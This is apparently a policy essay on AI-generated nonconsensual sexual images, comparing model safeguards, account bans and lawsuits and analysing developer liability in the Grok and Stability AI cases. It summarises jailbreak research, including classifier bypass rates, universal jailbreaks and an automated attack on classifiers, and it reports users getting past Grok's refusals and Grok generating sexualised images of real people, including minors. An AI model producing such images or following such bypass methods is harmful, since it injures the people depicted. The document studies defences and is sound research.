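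The team tested the system with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Against Claude, 86% of them succeeded when it had only its trained refusals, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier version of the system had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by invited testers, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

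Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four of the 339 participants got through every level, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), runs a check that needs little computing power on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a check that needs more. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran the second check on every exchange. On a service with a million requests a day, that would mean 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 extra refusals under the earlier system. Most of the refused requests were presumably harmless.

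Determined attackers can still get past model-level safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. But doing so had become much harder. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Few people have that expertise, and fewer would spend that long on an impulsive request.

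These results probably overstate how well a classifier would work against sexual images. Experts can list the steps in making a nerve agent, but whether a picture is nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) depends on who is in it and whether that person agreed. A filter that misses 4% of requests can also still stop a would-be weapon maker, who needs many correct answers in a row, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one picture.

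The study by Fontana and colleagues gives an idea of how many legitimate images a simple filter might block. The AI model they used to search for intimate images flagged 2,643 conversations, but the human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. If X had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped the confirmed images but wrongly blocked 1,117 others, about 2.3% of all acceptable images. A filter built for the purpose should do better. But three researchers who independently labelled a sample of the conversations sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate, so no filter setting would satisfy everyone.

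A filter can wrongly refuse people who need an answer, such as a doctor asking about injuries from abuse or a designer working on a swimwear catalogue. Users can also leave for a more permissive product, which gives a company a commercial reason to loosen its filters. The plaintiffs' lawyer in the class action against xAI and Stability AI says this is why Stability relaxed its safeguards after version 2. Stability rejects any suggestion that safety isn't a priority and says it has "robust safeguards".

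### Models that people run at home

Bans and nearly all these measures don't work on open-weight models, because people can run the models on their own computers. A filter supplied with the model is a separate program that the user can delete. Trained refusal is part of the weights, but users can undo it with further training, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

Filtering the training data is the most durable option, because a user has to teach the model what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small text models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material, far more than models with other safeguards could withstand, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the dangerous information if somebody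 supplied it in the request. Teaching a model what was filtered out may be easier for images. Fontana and colleagues cite research by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, who found many models on public download sites that had been adapted to depict particular people without their consent.

Some people use open-weight models through apps rather than running the models themselves. In the Tennessee case that is part of the class action, the plaintiffs say the images came from a phone app that relied on Stability's tools. The operator of such an app could filter requests and ban users even if Stability can't.

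### Safeguards, bans and lawsuits compared

| | Safeguards | Bans | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every request on the service | Accounts that the developer catches | A handful of users so far |
| Timing | Before the user gets the output | Usually after a violation | Months after the violation |
| Cost per case | Very low, after a large initial cost | Low to moderate, with reviews and appeals | High |
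| Typical error | A harmless request refused | A harmless user loses an account | An innocent person has to defend a court case |
| Displacement | To another service or a home model | The same, or a new account | Unmeasured |
| Evidence | Counts over time and direct tests | Company totals and studies of social media | No measured effect on misuse of AI |

The biggest advantage of safeguards is that they can act before an image is published. After that, even getting it taken down may be difficult. In a 2024 experiment by Qiwei and colleagues, described by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported nonconsensual nude images to X using its form for such images. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images the researchers reported as copyright violations.

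Safeguards also cost little per request, because the same classifier can check all of them. Building and testing the filters can be expensive, however, as can updating them when users find ways around them. xAI seems to have economised on this work. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Model-level safeguards produce more errors than bans or lawsuits, but the errors are less serious. A person whose harmless request is refused can usually rephrase it, while a wrongly banned customer may lose years of work and a wrongly sued one may need a lawyer. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse a request on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

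Safeguards have no clear advantage over bans in preventing displacement, because refused users can go elsewhere too. Marsh notes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Nobody has measured how many of Grok's users moved elsewhere after January, so the fall in images on X is an upper limit on the misuse that the restrictions prevented, at least among those users. Users who did move may still do less damage, because an image made in a private app doesn't automatically appear under the victim's own post.

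Legal threats haven't been shown to work better than model-level safeguards. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro of three forums where people make sexual deepfakes. Activity there did not fall after a new US law on such images.

Bans are most useful against people whom safeguards repeatedly fail to stop. Of the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 56%, and nine accounts for 20%. Those nine made about 310 images in the sample and probably more outside it. Closing their accounts after the first few images could have prevented up to a fifth of the known cases without refusing anyone else's request.

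Refusals can help a developer find such users earlier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that eventually defeated Anthropic's classifiers and one of OpenAI's. The attack triggered the classifiers many times before it succeeded, so the researchers recommend looking for patterns across requests as well as judging each one separately. Closing the account after the first dozen alarms would have interrupted the attack, but the developer would have needed the classifier to raise those alarms.

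Records from model-level safeguards could also support a lawsuit, as Grok's refusals do in xAI's case against Harwood. A lawsuit can help a developer identify people it couldn't identify from its own logs, as Microsoft's did with the Storm-2139 group.

A single refusal is poor grounds for a ban. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and someone makes 1,000 of them in a year. If the errors are independent, that user has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more. In practice the errors aren't independent, since a crime novelist or a toxicologist may set off the same filter every week. A human should therefore review the conversations before the developer closes the account.

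## Whether suing users moves liability away from developers

If a user sexualises someone's photograph with Grok, the person pictured can sue the user, xAI, which built the model, or both. The Next Web wrote that xAI's suit against Harwood "relocates responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard". But winning that suit wouldn't settle xAI's liability to anyone else, because an American judgment generally binds only the parties to the case. Harwood's alleged victims could still sue xAI and ask a different jury to decide who was at fault.

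A developer can try to shift the blame in several ways, and most of them don't require it to sue the user.

| Argument | What the developer gains if it works | Does it have to pursue the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The user repays what the developer owes the victim | Yes |
| Division of fault | It may owe only part of the award | No |
| Broken chain of causation | It owes nothing, because the user's act caused the harm | No |
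| Section 230 | The claim fails, often before trial | No |
| "Neutral tool" | Sympathy from the public, jurors and lawmakers | No |

### Who pays a $10 million award

Suppose a jury awards $10 million to a woman shown in a sexualised image. It finds the user 70% at fault and the developer 30%, but the user has only $50,000.

How much the developer pays depends mostly on how the state divides liability. Under joint and several liability, the woman can collect the whole $10 million award from either the developer or the user. If she takes the user's $50,000, the developer pays the other $9.95 million. It can demand the user's share from him afterwards, but he has nothing left. Under several-only liability, each owes only their own share. The developer pays its $3 million, the user pays $50,000 of his $7 million, and the woman never receives the remaining $6.95 million.

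An indemnity changes these results very little, even if a court would enforce it.

| Rule | Developer's final cost | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $9.95 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several, with an indemnity | $9.95 million | $10 million |
| Several-only | $3 million | $3.05 million |
| Several-only, and the developer collects its indemnity first | $2.95 million | $3 million |

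Under several-only liability, the indemnity makes the developer compete with the victim for the user's $50,000. If they divide it in proportion to what he owes each of them, she gets $35,000 and the developer gets $15,000. Under joint and several liability, it doesn't matter to her who gets the user's money, because the developer has to pay her whatever he can't.

So in this example, the rule for dividing liability is worth $6.95 million to the developer, and the indemnity is worth at most $50,000. An indemnity from a business with money or insurance, such as a company that licenses the model for its app, could be worth far more.

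State rules differ. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the damages unless it is more than 50% responsible, in which case it can owe all of them. If the jury put 50% of the fault on the developer, the developer would pay $5 million, and at 51% it would pay $9.95 million. Texas also lets a defendant ask the jury to assign fault to someone nobody has sued, including in some cases an unidentified criminal. xAI could therefore blame a user in a victim's lawsuit without suing him.

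California makes each defendant fully liable for economic losses, such as lost wages and therapy bills, but only for its own share of damages for emotional distress. Most of the harm from sexual images is distress. If distress accounted for $9 million of the award, the developer would pay $2.7 million of that and up to $1 million for the economic losses. In Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter (1991), a California appeals court applied this rule to a bar after an assailant attacked a man in its parking lot. The jury had put 75% of the fault on the assailant and 20% on the bar, so the bar owed only 20% of the damages for distress.

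The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, recommends instead that a business that carelessly fails to protect someone from a deliberate wrong should also pay the wrongdoer's share of the damages. Otherwise, the worse the user behaves, the less the company that should have stopped him has to pay. Opponents argue that a company with 30% of the fault shouldn't pay nearly the whole award just because it is the only party with money. Legislators in many states have accepted this argument, and the resulting laws probably protect AI developers more than any lawsuit against a user could.

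### The user's crime as a defence

A developer can also argue that it owes nothing because the user's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. This argument usually fails if the developer should have foreseen that kind of act. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked can't blame a theft entirely on the thief, because locks are there to prevent theft.

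xAI's best evidence for this defence is the effort Harwood allegedly made, with false names and repeated rewording. But Virginia's attorney general alleges that people openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits and that Musk's companies were slow to respond, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. If that is true, xAI could have foreseen persistent users as well as casual ones. The defence is also weaker for images made after January 3, when Musk publicly warned people against making illegal content with Grok. And each time xAI sues a user for getting past its safeguards, it becomes harder for the company to call the next similar case unforeseeable.

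Negligence law requires reasonable precautions, so a developer isn't automatically negligent because it foresaw misuse. A developer whose model refuses most harmful requests may meet that standard even if a few users still obtain harmful output. The quality of Grok's safeguards is therefore likely to matter more in these cases than whether Harwood broke his contract.

OpenAI has used its terms to blame a user without suing anyone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the chatbot. It cited terms that banned minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and banned everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT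 had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to work. The answer states OpenAI's defences and doesn't show that a court accepted them.

Blaming the user protects a developer much more when the user is also the person who was harmed. If a jury found that user 70% at fault for a $10 million loss, California law would reduce the award to $3 million. Texas law would allow no award, because the user was more than half responsible. The same rules can apply when a family sues over a user's death. In the image cases, the victim is usually someone else, who did not ask for the picture and may never have used Grok. xAI can argue that Harwood should pay his alleged victims, but it can't reduce their claims by treating his misuse as their fault.

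### Section 230 and the "neutral tool"

Section 230 is the US law that generally shields online services from liability for content provided by someone else. It could be a developer's most valuable defence because it can end a case before the company has to hand over documents or face a jury. But it doesn't protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. St. Clair's lawyers rely on this limit, arguing that "material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", according to The Verge.

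xAI could reply that the user supplies both the photograph and the idea. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, a federal appeals court said that a website loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. Offering "neutral tools" that people then misuse isn't enough. xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool" closely resembles that language. So does Musk's January warning, which compared making an illegal image with Grok to uploading one. Section 230 usually protects a website that merely hosts an upload.

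The comparison with uploading a picture doesn't fit Grok's images very well. An uploader already has the picture, but when a user gives Grok a photograph of someone fully clothed, Grok generates a body that wasn't in the photograph. xAI's argument would be stronger if a user had written a defamatory paragraph and Grok had only corrected the spelling. It is uncertain how courts will treat cases between these extremes.

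xAI also has to avoid undermining itself in different courts. It is challenging a Minnesota law against AI nudification tools as a violation of the First Amendment. If Grok's images are the company's own speech, that challenge gets stronger, but the Section 230 defence gets weaker because the content no longer comes from someone else. If they are the users' speech, the reverse is true. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state's lawyers point out that xAI itself called the output "images and videos that users create". They argue that the company therefore has no speech of its own to defend.

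To support this, Minnesota quoted a ruling in Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019) about tools that help other people communicate. The court gave a website Section 230 protection. If judges accepted Minnesota's view that Grok only helps users make their own content, the state might win its case and give xAI a better defence against victims' claims.

Section 230 may not apply to some claims. Lieff Cabraser's class action relies partly on the federal Trafficking Victims Protection Act, and Congress has exempted some sex-trafficking claims from Section 230. The firm would still have to show that the companies' conduct fits the exemption.

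Outside court, in its November statement about the state lawsuits, xAI called for offenders to be prosecuted and said that it acts against them. It said it had promptly tightened Grok's protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse it. It also tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", AsiaOne reports. Hardly anyone would object to prosecuting people who make CSAM, but there is disagreement over whether xAI should also be liable for making it easy to produce.

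In his Techdirt article about the Harwood case, Masnick agrees with much of xAI's premise and says he has long thought that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what they do. But he objects to xAI bringing this suit, because Musk had publicly joined in the trend and xAI's complaint leaves out the company's part in building and promoting the tool. These views are consistent, because a user can owe his victims compensation without owing anything to the company that supplied the tool. Masnick's objection is mostly moral, though a jury dividing fault might well want to hear how xAI promoted Grok.

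### The people in the pictures

Most lawsuits over the images concern xAI's own conduct. A South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in California on January 23, 2026, after Grok altered a photograph of her, fully clothed, to show her in a bikini and posted the result on X. The image stayed up for three days, and she missed work while trying to get it removed. Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and misuse of her likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). She alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data. xAI can't rebut that allegation by showing that the user was at fault, because it chose the training data before the user entered a prompt.

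xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to move the case to Texas under X's terms. It also asked for a pause during related criminal proceedings, as KQED reported. On September 28 the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A pause could have delayed the women's case for years. Prosecuting a user can therefore help a developer even when it doesn't reduce what the developer owes, by making victims wait.

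Lieff Cabraser filed a separate class action on behalf of people whose childhood photographs were turned into CSAM. The case began in March against xAI alone, and the firm added Stability AI in July. It proposes one nationwide class for each company and seeks both compensation and punitive damages.

The plaintiffs' claims under Masha's Law could be very expensive for the companies. This federal law lets people who were victims of certain child-abuse crimes as minors claim $150,000 each without proving the size of their loss, so a class of 1,000 people could seek $150 million. But the plaintiffs have to connect each company to one of those crimes, most of which require knowledge or intent. xAI can argue that its users committed the crimes, and that argument has legal force against these claims. xAI could make it whether or not it had sued any of those users.

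Stability AI can't easily shift blame by suing users, since it often doesn't know who they are. The plaintiffs accuse it of training early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM and of relaxing its safeguards to win back users. Other businesses then allegedly built nudify apps on its models. Stability may have a better causation defence than xAI, because it didn't operate those apps or produce the images on its own service. But if it relaxed the safeguards knowing how people would use its models, it would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

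Another proposed class action, filed in California in August, accuses xAI of training Grok on abusive images made with the chatbot, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff can prove this, blaming the user will help xAI much less, because the company would have used the images itself after the user made them.

The Arkansas cases are the best test of whether suing a user moves liability away from the developer, because xAI and the families are in court over the same photographer. Two families sued xAI in July, and xAI sued the photographer, Bloodworth, in August. Potts Law Firm's title for the first family's case names three of Musk's companies but not Bloodworth. Leaving him out makes sense if the families want money. Minnesota's lawyers, citing WIRED, told a court that SpaceX had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible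 losses from Grok claims and other litigation.

But it also involves a risk. In Arkansas, each defendant is generally liable only for its own share of the fault. If one defendant can't pay, a judge can increase another's share, but a 30% share can rise only to 40%, which would raise the developer's bill in the $10 million example from $3 million to $4 million. The judge may not be able to do this for fault that the jury assigns to someone the family didn't sue, and xAI's suit against Bloodworth doesn't make him a defendant in the family's suit.

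Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing xAI in the High Court in London over sexualised images that Grok users made of her. The claim was still pending in July. Section 230 doesn't apply in England, where parties liable for the same damage generally each owe the victim the full amount. If Asato won, xAI would probably have to pay the whole award and then try to recover some of it from any users it could find.

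### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

Liability in the two state cases filed on November 23, 2026, is even harder to shift to users. Both cases rely on consumer protection law and concern what Musk's companies told the public as well as what Grok produced, and punishing users would not change whether those statements were accurate. Virginia says that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about preventing users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, when Grok's app and website still allowed it. It also quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent". The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) similarly accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexual images made without consent.

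Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be decided at trial. A thousand violations would cost the companies $2.5 million and a million would cost $2.5 billion, so the method of counting could matter more than anything else in the case. Rankin reports that the state also wants the companies to give up their "ill-gotten gains". Oregon is asking for any profits the companies have made from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026). It would be very odd for xAI to recover those profits through an indemnity against Harwood, because he would be replacing money that xAI shouldn't have made.

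Virginia also argues that limiting image generation to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". xAI can answer that the limit greatly reduced the number of images. But Virginia's argument explains why the states want the profits, because a company that earned money from misuse could otherwise sue a few of the people responsible and keep the revenue from the rest.

### How a suit against a user can hurt the developer

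xAI's complaint against Harwood describes how he got past Grok's refusals, which a victim's lawyer might otherwise have spent months finding out. Federal evidence rules generally let people use a company's own statements against it, including statements from other cases. The same rules usually stop them from using later improvements to a product as proof that the earlier version was defective. So xAI could probably have strengthened Grok's filters without giving victims much evidence, but it created some by suing Harwood.

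xAI would also have to explain to a jury why the figures in the complaint differ from Musk's earlier statement. In January, he wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, adding "Literally zero", but the complaint counts tens of thousands of reports to NCMEC. The two don't necessarily conflict, because a report can concern an uploaded file or an attempt that Grok refused.

xAI presented its enforcement numbers in the Harwood case to show how seriously it took its rules, and Minnesota later used the same numbers against it. In its August brief, the state cited the company's 70,000 reports as evidence that existing laws against users weren't stopping misuse. It added that xAI "knows how to identify and quantify illegal uses" but had failed to stop them.

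The state also cited xAI's lawsuits against users. A company challenging a law under the First Amendment can sometimes rely on its customers' rights as well as its own, if their interests are similar. Minnesota argued that xAI couldn't represent users who make nudified images, because it bans and sues them. The argument is clever but not conclusive, because xAI can say that it is defending customers who make lawful pictures, such as political satire, and whom it has no reason to sue. The state's account of the ruling it won in September doesn't mention the argument, and an appeals court has since sided with xAI for now.

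Another admission in the Minnesota case may be more damaging to xAI. The company told the court that it could switch off particular image-editing features, according to the state's brief. Someone suing over a defective design often has to show that a safer one was possible, and xAI's admission helps to show this.

A user whom xAI sues can also demand documents about how the safeguards worked. Harwood may not do this, because he faces criminal charges and anything he says could be used against him. A defendant with money and a good lawyer might, and the documents could later help victims. Roblox and Twitch risked less when they sued banned users, because the harassment in those cases came from people rather than a model the company had built.

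Suing users may still help xAI defend against punitive damages. To win them, plaintiffs usually have to show that a company knowingly disregarded a serious danger, or something close to it. A record of bans, reports and lawsuits is evidence that it didn't. The lawsuits are weak evidence about xAI's conduct in January, though, because it didn't file its first one over images until July. Its reports to NCMEC would be more useful, at least if they contained enough information for the police to act on.

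### Laws aimed at the tool

Minnesota's nudification law makes many of these arguments irrelevant because the penalty is for offering the tool, so there is no user's share to subtract. From August 1, 2026, it bars website operators, software developers and others from letting people make realistic images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person's body which the original picture didn't show. The penalty can reach $500,000 for each "access, download, or use", according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). At that maximum, 20 uses would cost a company $10 million, as much as the award in the example. Victims can also sue for damages.

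xAI complained that this is strict liability, meaning that a company can break the law without intending to or being careless. It objected in particular that the law covers developers "whose terms of service prohibit nudification and who enforce those terms". If that is how the law works, a developer could ban, report and sue every misuser it found and still owe the penalty.

The state says it needs such a law because pursuing users isn't enough. Prosecutors need a person they can identify and bring before a Minnesota court, and the state says more than half of victims don't know who made the images. Its lawyers also argued that the harm occurs when the tool makes the picture, even if the user never shares it.

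The main objection to the law is that it restricts lawful speech. xAI says the law has no exceptions for artistic, medical or political images and covers body parts people routinely show in public, according to Fortune (2026). Masnick thinks the law is badly drafted because it could apply to people who edit pictures of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but opposed the final one. Minnesota answers that satire usually isn't realistic enough to count, and that consenting adults can take a nude photograph instead. That answer does little for an artist who wants to use AI on a picture of herself, and the legislature could have avoided the problem by adding an exception for consent.

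Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. He found that xAI's wait of nearly three months to sue suggested it didn't fear immediate harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it gives little idea of how the appeal will end.

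The law had an effect while it was in force. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI had told the court that it would have to restrict Grok's image editing, and by September 4 it had changed the product in Minnesota. The threat of large penalties against the developer thus changed what users could do within about five weeks, without the state having to find any of them. The change may also have blocked some harmless pictures, as critics of the law had predicted.

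The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools, part of the AI Act, has applied since December 2, 2026. Fines for prohibited practices under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, regulators must consider what the company did to reduce the harm to the people affected. Compensating someone shown in an image or getting the image taken down would be relevant. xAI's suit against Harwood seeks damages for xAI, so a regulator seems to have less reason to count it in the company's favour.
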